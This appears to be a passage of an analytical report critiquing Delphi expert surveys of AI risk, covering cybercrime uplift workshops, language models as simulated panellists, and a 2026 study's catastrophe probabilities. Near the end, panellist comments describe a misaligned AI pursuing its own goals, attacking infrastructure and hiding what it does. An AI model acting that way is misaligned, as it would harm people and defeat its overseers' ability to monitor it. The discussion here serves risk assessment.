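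Sackman thought that anonymity let everyone avoid responsibility. The organiser only reports what the experts said, each expert can blame unnamed colleagues, and the client can claim to have followed the best available advice.

### Replies to Sackman and changes in practice

According to Sackman's report, Delphi's defenders answered such criticism by saying that the technique was not a psychological test, so standards for tests did not apply. They also said it was a tool, and that a tool doesn't need a new experiment every time someone uses it. Sackman accepted the second argument for rulers and voltmeters but not for questionnaires, whose results depend on how people administer them. He was right about reliability. Each new Delphi study has new questions and new panellists, so good agreement between panels in one study doesn't guarantee it in the next.

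The defenders also pointed to Delphi's accuracy on almanac questions and short-term predictions. Sackman replied that simple facts about the past reveal little about complex future events. When Martino planned to compare old Delphi forecasts with what had happened, Sackman objected that people would again be using opinion to decide which forecasts had come true.

Participants in McGregor's experiment gave numerical answers that followed whatever figures he had supplied. This is a good reply to another defence of Delphi, that its answers are objective because they are numerical.

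A stronger defence is that Sackman was often describing badly run studies, and some organisers have run better ones. For the 2025 survey of AI risks, the organisers tested their questions in a pilot, published their criteria for admitting experts, reported how many people dropped out and gave confidence intervals. Many of the panellists put their names to the paper, which restores some accountability without revealing who gave which estimate. The IDEA protocol addresses the charge of induced consensus by not requiring panellists to agree.

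Guidance has also improved. In 2023 RAND published a manual by Khodyakov and colleagues with a checklist for planning a Delphi study or judging a finished one. But almost 50 years after Sackman's report, they still saw a lack of guidance on how to conduct rigorous Delphi studies. They also describe the method as a way to develop a group consensus that serves as "a form of evidence", a use of agreement that Sackman distrusted.

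Better reporting can do less about his criticism of the technique's reliability than about his other criticisms. A checklist can make organisers explain how they chose their panel, but readers can't tell how much that choice affected the results unless another panel answers the same questions.

### Two groups in one workshop

A two-hour online workshop on AI and cybercrime came close to such a test. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how much increasingly capable language models would help a criminal group develop malware. They told the experts to assume that the group had a 25% chance of success without a model, and then to consider five levels of model capability. Each level was defined by the hardest exercise the model could solve in a standard set of security tests.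 The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these exercises.

The organisers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable. They put colleagues in different groups and included people from the public and private sectors in each, so neither group was obviously better qualified. At each level, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it within their group and two and a half minutes to revise it. The table shows the averages of their final estimates.

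| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
| 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

The two groups' estimates differ by an average of 16.6 percentage points. At the highest capability level, group A thought the model would add 47 points to the criminals' chance of success, while group B thought it would add 13. The correlation between the two groups' averages is still 0.96, because both rose with capability.

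Each group had settled on its own argument, and they disagreed mainly about what the test results meant for the real world. Members of group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a great deal. Members of group B thought the exercises were neat, isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. They also thought few criminals would know how to use a model well.

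Discussion didn't bring the groups' estimates closer, which is unsurprising because the groups discussed the exercises separately. Over the four higher levels, the average gap was 19.1 points before discussion and 20.5 points after. This average excludes the lowest level because one member of group B changed an answer there from 75% to 30%. Even the first estimates at the higher levels were not fully independent, because each group had already discussed the levels below.

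At the highest level, only three people in group A and two in group B still gave estimates. Both people in group B said 38%, while the lowest answer in group A was 70%. Close agreement within a panel therefore doesn't show that another panel would agree with it.

Groups this small can't show how much two ordinary panels would typically differ. The organisers invited 20 people and 11 accepted, but two of those couldn't attend and another two left after an hour. The more worried people may have ended up in group A by chance.

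Some of the disagreement also came from ambiguity in the question. Participants wanted to know how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that participants were making different assumptions, and excluded two experts from the main analysis for misunderstanding the question. A second panel with the same beliefs about the risk would still give different probabilities if it read the question differently.

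### Ten quantities in a ransomware model

The workshop covered a single step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that modelled a whole ransomware scenario. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. They estimated ten quantities, including the number of attackers, the attackers' chance of completing particular steps and the damage they do. The experts estimated each quantity at five levels of AI capability, which meant 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with an online discussion in between.

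One panel of nine experts can't show what another nine would have said, but the spread of its answers indicates where a second panel would be most likely to differ. The experts' answers varied much more on amounts, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than on probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit. Their estimates of amounts also varied more for more capable models.

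The organisers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation between range width and distance from the average, calculated for each expert, ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore about as sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. A panel with more such experts would report narrower ranges without knowing any more about the risk.

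On a panel this small, one person's mistake can also affect the result. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. Another gave the same estimate for one quantity at every level of capability.

Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of amounts were often lower, by up to 70%. When the researchers calculated the total risk, the human estimates of the increase in risk due to AI were much larger than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times as large. Because the risk model multiplies the amounts together, two panels can agree on nearly every probability and still disagree greatly about the risk.

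The study covers nine attack scenarios, but human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one. The simulated experts made the estimates for the other eight, and one human expert checked these for implausible values. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Language models as panellists

Researchers have turned to simulated experts because real ones are scarce and expensive. Murray and colleagues explain in their general methodology that few people know both AI and a particular field of risk. Some work on AI in Delphi studies has aims other than estimating probabilities. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), for example, proposes a way to classify how strongly experts agree.

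Lorenz and Fritz ran the most thorough test of language models as panellists. They gave a model five expert personas, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. In the full procedure, another instance of the model acts as the facilitator between rounds. Repeating the malware workshop with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

The study checked accuracy using the published scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panel estimated one hidden score at a time from the other scores and descriptions of the systems. For GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the two frontier models in the study, the correlations between estimated and actual scores were 0.91 to 0.98. The average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

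The panels' accuracy depended on having the systems' names and descriptions. When the researchers removed them, the correlations within each type of task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. Memory of the published scores doesn't seem to explain the accuracy, because the errors were about three to four times as large when the researchers prompted the models to recall scores on one benchmark directly.

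The benchmark test had only one round, so the five personas were just a statistical group, and these results do not show that the Delphi procedure works with language models. The task was also easier than estimating most risks, because the panel could see how similar systems had scored on the same test. A panel estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe has no such list of similar cases with known outcomes.

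The personas' ranges were less accurate than their best estimates, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. The ranges had no stated confidence level, so there is no exact target to compare these figures with. But anyone who treated the ranges as the limits of what was plausible would have been wrong at least a fifth of the time.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared the model panels with human ones. In the malware workshop, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8, both less than the 16.6 points between the human groups. Because the human groups were that far apart, GPT-5.1's estimates must have differed from group B's by at least 11.6 points on average. The comparison shows that a language model can give estimates close to those of some experts, but it doesn't test whether those experts are right.

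In the ransomware study, the model panels gave probabilities close to the human medians but differed widely on amounts. The table shows the final medians at the highest level of AI capability.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

The two model panels had the same personas and briefing, but one panel's estimate of the number of attackers was more than six times the other's. Their rationales don't explain the gap. Both cite the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, but they differ widely on how much those obstacles would hold attackers back.

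### Why five personas are not five experts

Five human experts have read different things and worked in different places, so some of their errors cancel. Errors are less likely to cancel among five personas on one language model, because they all draw on the same training. A persona changes the point of view the model answers from, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks or remove a bias that affects all its answers.

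In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz measured how far estimates differed between personas and between models. In the first round, different personas on the same model were 2.4 points apart on average, while the same persona on different models was 4.8 points apart. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Someone who saw only one model's final answers would think the panel had almost settled the question, even though changing the model would move the estimate nearly nine times as much as changing the persona.

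The choice of personas also made little difference in the malware study. Replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the average estimate by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.1. Adding more personas would make the average steadier, but it would still depend almost as much on the model.

Barrett and colleagues proposed a Delphi study run entirely with language models, partly because other people could reproduce its results. But running the same model again is more like asking the same panel twice than recruiting a second one. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates, rather than final ones, and by the disagreement between different models. Different models may also share errors, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

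### A question with two meanings

Cheap reruns do make it easier to investigate why panels disagree. In the ransomware study, both model panels estimated a much lower average ransom than the human experts did. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000, but the question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. Someone could start from $550,000, or count non-payers as zero and start from 30% of that figure, $165,000.

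The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five personas in each model panel started from about $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the models' reasoning, because Claude Opus 4.1's written rationales did not mention the calculation. Organisers who had only that panel's estimates and rationales could easily have mistaken the gap for a disagreement about ransomware.

Feedback made the problem worse in one panel. The only Claude Opus 4.1 persona that started from $550,000 first estimated $575,000 for the least capable AI. When feedback showed that this was unusually high, it lowered the estimate to $275,000. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and suggested that the others had confused the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. A median or a histogram would not have shown which persona had answered the question the organisers intended.

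The researchers then reworded the question to make clear that it covered only victims who pay. In the new first round, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. The result confirms that the wording had caused the gap, but it is weak evidence that the models judge ransomware as well as people do. The human median for that AI was also $550,000, so both kinds of panel were largely repeating a number from the briefing. For the most capable AI, where the panels had to use more judgement, the first-round medians were $700,000 for GPT-5.1, $750,000 for the human experts and $1 million for Claude Opus 4.1.

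## Reading the catastrophe probabilities in a 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

Saeri and colleagues obtained 48 estimates of the probability of catastrophe, one for each of 24 AI risks in each of two scenarios. To use an estimate, readers need to know which event the panellists had in mind, but the panellists' written comments show that they were not all thinking of the same one.

### Design and results

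The risks, which ranged from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals, came from a catalogue that MIT researchers compiled from 74 earlier lists. Of the 272 panellists, 163 said they knew enough to judge AI's lack of transparency, but only 34 said they knew enough to judge environmental harm.

For each risk, they spread their 100 points twice, once for business as usual and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts against AI risks. The table shows the mean probability of catastrophe by 2030 for the five risks with the highest mean severity, the average level of harm on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

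| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%. With mitigations, only five did, but all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

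The count of 18 is uncertain. The interval for false information extends below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below that level. They chose 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, not as an objective threshold.

The drop between the two scenarios doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy. One panellist pictured limits on computing power and compulsory testing before release, while another thought the words "cost-effective" ruled out the spending that safety requires. The organisers had kept the description short to avoid steering panellists with numbers, and they accept that this added noise.

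Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the harm estimates moved between rounds, but they have published their data. Some panellists did revise their scores. One changed theirs for competitive dynamics after reading the comments and concluding that many severe scenarios begin with companies cutting corners. But panellists had limited material to learn from. In round three, the feedback on AI that pursues its own goals included 12 comments on panellists' reasoning, although 125 panellists had claimed expertise in that risk. A language model summarised the comments.

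### What counted as a catastrophe

The scale covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, money, the environment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, the collapse of democracy worldwide and a total surveillance state each counted as catastrophic.

Suppose a panellist thinks a risk has a 15% chance of causing losses of more than $100 billion, an 8% chance of doing comparable damage to democracy and a 1% chance of killing a million people. The panellist should put between 15 and 24 points on the top level, depending on how much these outcomes overlap. Someone planning for mass casualties needs the 1%, but the survey recorded only the combined figure. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless begins with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions".

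The thresholds also differ greatly in severity. Treating a $100 billion loss as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000, far less than the figure governments of rich countries use when weighing safety measures. In the other direction, Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Even within one area, the scale uses words and numbers that describe different events. It calls a loss of $100 billion or more "economic collapse", but $100 billion is only about 0.1% of annual world output. Panellists had to imagine a fairly ordinary event if they went by the number, but an unprecedented disaster if they went by the description.

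Several panellists noticed the problem. Some spread the $100 billion over five years and argued that AI-assisted scams or cyberattacks already cost more than $20 billion a year, so the catastrophe was already under way. Another called the question "severely flawed" and argued that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 lost a year's work, the damage would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. This panellist also asked about the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion.

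A panellist who believed that scams had already passed the threshold should have put nearly all 100 points on the top level. Since no risk had a mean above 21.5% for that level, most panellists must have thought the damage was smaller or read the threshold differently. The organisers had tested the scale on six people, who thought aloud as they answered. The organisers defend the scale as a compromise needed to compare 24 very different risks, and suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one.

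### What the answer form may have added

Someone with no opinion who splits 100 points equally over five severity levels gives catastrophe, the top level, 20%. If a quarter of a panel did this and everyone else gave catastrophe nothing, the mean would be 5%. All 24 risks had a mean of at least 5%, even with mitigations. The highest-ranked risks had a mean severity of about 3.5, whereas equal splitting by everyone would have produced 3, so the panel as a whole didn't split its points equally. But a few such answers can raise the mean substantially when most panellists believe the probability of catastrophe is close to zero.

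Round numbers can have the same effect. The form accepted very small figures, and one panellist entered 0.1%. But someone who thinks a catastrophe is "very unlikely" may well write 5 or 1 without considering whether they mean one in 20 or one in 1,000. A panellist asked how much of the difference between the two scenarios came from people's habit of shifting their answers by a round 5 or 10 points.

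The ratings for "AI welfare", the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, are the clearest reason to distrust the 5% figure. The scale had no column for harm to AI systems, and panellists were unsure whether to estimate harm to AI or to people. One was more than 99.999% sure that the risk as described amounted to nothing. Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main charts and advised against reading its ratings as a judgement of its importance. Yet they included it among the 24 risks when they stated that every risk kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

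### A mean probability and a share of the panel

The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". But 21.5% was the average probability panellists gave, not the proportion who held that opinion. A panel of 200 would produce the same average if everyone answered 21.5%, or if 43 were certain of a catastrophe and 157 ruled it out. The headline also replaced the event the panel assessed, a catastrophe caused by dangerous capabilities, with the development of those capabilities, which is far more likely.

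The wording on the researchers' own website encourages the same mistake. A caption in MIT's *Delphi findings* describes the bars in one chart as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", although the experts did not have to choose a single level. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has a headline stating that 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, which makes the figure sound like a measurement, though the sentence underneath attributes it to the experts.

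Panellists disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the result that attracted the headlines. Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" on this probability, so the mean estimate may be well above the median.

The organisers tested for consensus only on the questions about who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and a minimum share of panellists to give the median itself (more than 60% according to the paper, more than 50% according to the supplement). Journalists' claims that the experts agreed are therefore correct for many of those ratings, but not for the probability of catastrophe.

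### How much of the harm is due to AI

Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, announced the results on an online forum. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI might simply have become associated with the risks, because people are building it into almost everything, without having increased them.

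Suppose criminals who use AI do $120 billion of damage over five years, and that without AI they would have done $110 billion. This is a catastrophe if all the damage involving AI counts, but one level lower if only the $10 billion that AI added counts. The survey had no scenario without AI, so its results don't show which method panellists used. One panellist raised the question in a comment about a medical formula that underestimates some patients' need for a kidney transplant, asking whether the deaths should be compared with a world in which doctors had a better test or one in which those patients got no test.

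Forecasters who have thought at length about which catastrophes would involve AI still disagree. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, some participants expected AI to be so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main causes that don't involve AI were substantial risks. Two people could therefore expect the same events but give very different probabilities for an "AI catastrophe".

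### Comparison with the 2022 tournament

The Delphi panel's 21.5% is about 60 times the 0.35% that the median AI expert gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030 in the 2022 tournament, and more than 2,000 times the median superforecaster's 0.01%. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap to their more lenient definition of catastrophe, since the tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

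Whether the definition can explain so large a gap depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose each tenfold increase in deaths multiplies the probability by *r*. The step from one million to 800 million is log₁₀(800), or about 2.9 tenfold increases, so:

P(more than 800 million deaths) = P(more than 1 million deaths) × *r*^2.9

The table applies this to two starting points. In the first, the whole 21.5% refers to deaths. In the second, a tenth of it refers to deaths and the rest to financial and other harms.

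| Each tenfold increase in deaths is | Starting from 21.5% | Starting from 2.15% |
|---|---|---|
| half as likely | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| a quarter as likely | 0.38% | 0.038% |
| a tenth as likely | 0.027% | 0.0027% |

The stricter definition could explain the whole gap with the tournament's experts. For that, the probability would have to fall to about a quarter of its value with each tenfold increase if it starts at 21.5%, or to about half if it starts at 2.15%. To match the superforecasters from 21.5%, it would have to fall to a fourteenth each time, so the definition is less likely to explain the whole gap with them.

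Other differences could also matter. The tournament took place three years earlier, before ChatGPT, and reported medians. Its question covered AI as a whole, while the Delphi figure covers one of 24 risks. The two results are therefore compatible, but reconciling them requires so many assumptions that neither can confirm the other.

Saeri and colleagues add that their estimates are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. This is a loose test, since any figure from 2.15% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 21.5%. The platform question they cite also uses different thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

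### Eighteen risks at 10% each

A reader who sees 18 risks with a 10% chance of catastrophe may want to know the chance that at least one of them happens. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, it would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

The study doesn't support combining its probabilities into an 85% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn that they never asked for this joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) repeats their advice not to combine the figures.

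A shared cause can greatly lower the probability of at least one catastrophe. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of advancing much faster than society can adapt. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 34% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, each has a 2% chance. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the probability of at least one catastrophe is 48%, compared with 85% if the risks were independent. If a single event would set off all 18, the probability falls to 10%.

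The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so two of the highest estimates partly cover the same event. Other categories are causes of harm more than kinds of harm. One panellist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to unsafe AI in other categories. Another gave lack of transparency a low figure because its consequences already appeared under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable, but adding up estimates from panellists who took different approaches counts some catastrophes several times and others once.

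### What five quiet years would show

Suppose 2030 arrives without a catastrophe from a risk to which the panel gave 10%. A critic who had said 1% will feel vindicated, but the evidence barely favours the critic:

P(no catastrophe, if the probability was 1%) / P(no catastrophe, if it was 10%) = 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally credible should now give the critic's a 52% chance of being the better one. About 120 years without a catastrophe, with the risk unchanged, would favour the critic's 1% over the panel's 10% by a factor of ten, whereas a single catastrophe would favour the panel's estimate by the same factor.

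Watching all 18 risks does less to settle whether the panel or the critic is right than it seems to, because the risks may share a cause. If they were independent, seeing no catastrophes would be 5.6 times as likely under the critic's estimates as under the panel's. With the shared cause in the example above, the panel's estimates imply a 52% chance of no catastrophes. The critic's estimates, treated as 18 independent risks of 1%, imply an 83% chance, which is only 1.6 times as high.

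Less extreme events are more common, and forecasts of them are easier to check. The panellists also estimated probabilities for lower levels of harm, such as "substantial" harm, which for physical harm meant between one and 99 deaths. But several thought harm of that size had already happened, so correct forecasts of it would show little skill. And a panel that judged moderate harm well could still be very wrong about catastrophes, because it had no experience of them.

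Forecasts of intermediate events may give earlier feedback if they are worded precisely enough. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Whether the suspension counts depends on the exact meaning of "initial public release" and "safety grounds", so the wording may affect forecasters' scores.

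### What the study can support

The survey is better evidence about which risks experts worry about than about how likely a catastrophe is. If the scale inflates every figure by a similar amount, the ranking still holds. But different people rated each risk, so a group of unusually worried specialists can push its own subject up the ranking. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

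One part of the survey avoids this difficulty because all the panellists saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation came second, with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth, with 21.6%. These three were also among the five risks with the highest mean severity, which makes their high ranking more credible. Excessive reliance on AI, by contrast, ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th by severity.

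The exact order means little because the confidence intervals of the top five catastrophe estimates all overlap, and their mean severities differ by only 0.05 points. The order also depends on the measure. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest mean severity, but panellists gave it a lower probability of catastrophe than three other risks in the table. Risks can have the same mean severity but different probabilities of catastrophe. For example, a risk that is equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic scores 3, the same as one that is certain to do "substantial" harm.

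The comments may be more useful than either ranking because they show what people would need to find out to settle their disagreements. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, one panellist expected systems by 2030 to complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned system carry out sustained attacks on infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller, more frequent losses. A third denied that AI has goals of its own. Long before there are catastrophes to count, researchers can test how long a task AI can complete and whether it hides what it is doing.

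Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the study, said in MIT Sloan's announcement that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable. If the catastrophe is a million deaths, that argument holds even if the estimates are much too high. With a true probability of 1% over five years instead of 10%, the expected toll is still at least 2,000 deaths a year. But if the catastrophe is a $100 billion loss, a 1% probability means an expected loss of $200 million a year, which is small for the world economy. The case for calling the risk intolerable therefore depends on the probability of a million deaths, which the survey did not separate from the probability of a $100 billion loss.

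### Alternatives to a single probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how much experts don't know. He imagines a die with only three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, a person might say one in three, the proportion among the visible sides. But any of the three hidden sides could also have a star, so the die could have stars on anywhere from one to four of its six sides.

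Lohn calls the one-sixth Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the four-sixths Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The difference between them is ignorance. He proposes recording an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). The corresponding probability is:

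*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

The formula ignores *I*, so a panel's 21.5% could stand for very different states of knowledge.

| | *C* (Belief) | *N* | *I* | Plausibility (*C* + *I*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who claims full knowledge | 0.215 | 0.785 | 0 | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Expert who knows very little | 0.0215 | 0.0785 | 0.9 | 92.2% | 21.5% |

The expert in the second row has little evidence that a catastrophe is coming and only slightly more reason to rule one out. A government that heard from this expert would gain much more from further research than one that heard from the expert in the first row.

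The method might also show what people disagree about. In the eight-week debate about AI risk in 2023, the typical sceptic and the typical worried participant gave probabilities that differed by a factor of about 250. Lohn shows that both could have had the same Belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics saw strong evidence against a catastrophe and the worried participants saw hardly any evidence either way. He doesn't think this happened, because the two groups found different arguments convincing, but nobody asked them the question that would have shown whether he is right.

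Combining several experts' answers is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, and assumes that each has independent evidence. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of 4.2%. If they represent ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming and that experts will find Belief as hard to estimate as probability. Organisers also could not use the Brier score to check an expert's record of Beliefs, because the score needs a probability.

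His practical advice doesn't depend on the combination rules. He would still ask for the probability, then ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't. Organisers could easily add both questions to a Delphi form. The answers wouldn't make the probability more accurate, but they would show whether a panel's 10% was based on evidence or reflected a lack of it.

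### Questions to ask about a Delphi risk figure

- **What would have to happen, by when, and who would decide that it had?** If several kinds of harm qualify, look for a separate figure for the one that matters to you.
- **Does the figure cover all the harm in which the cause plays a part, or only the harm it adds?**
- **Is it a mean, a median or a share of the panel?** With access to the individual answers, you can calculate the others.
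- **What would someone with no opinion have answered?** An estimate close to that default needs other support.
- **How many people answered this particular question, and how many declined or dropped out?** The size of the whole panel can hide a small group.
- **What did the panel say in the first round, and what did it see before revising?**
- **Has anyone asked other people about the same event with the same deadline?** If the thresholds differ, work out how much of the gap they could explain before deciding who is more worried.
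- **Would your decision change if the figure were ten times too high or ten times too low?** If it wouldn't, you can act without settling which panel is right.
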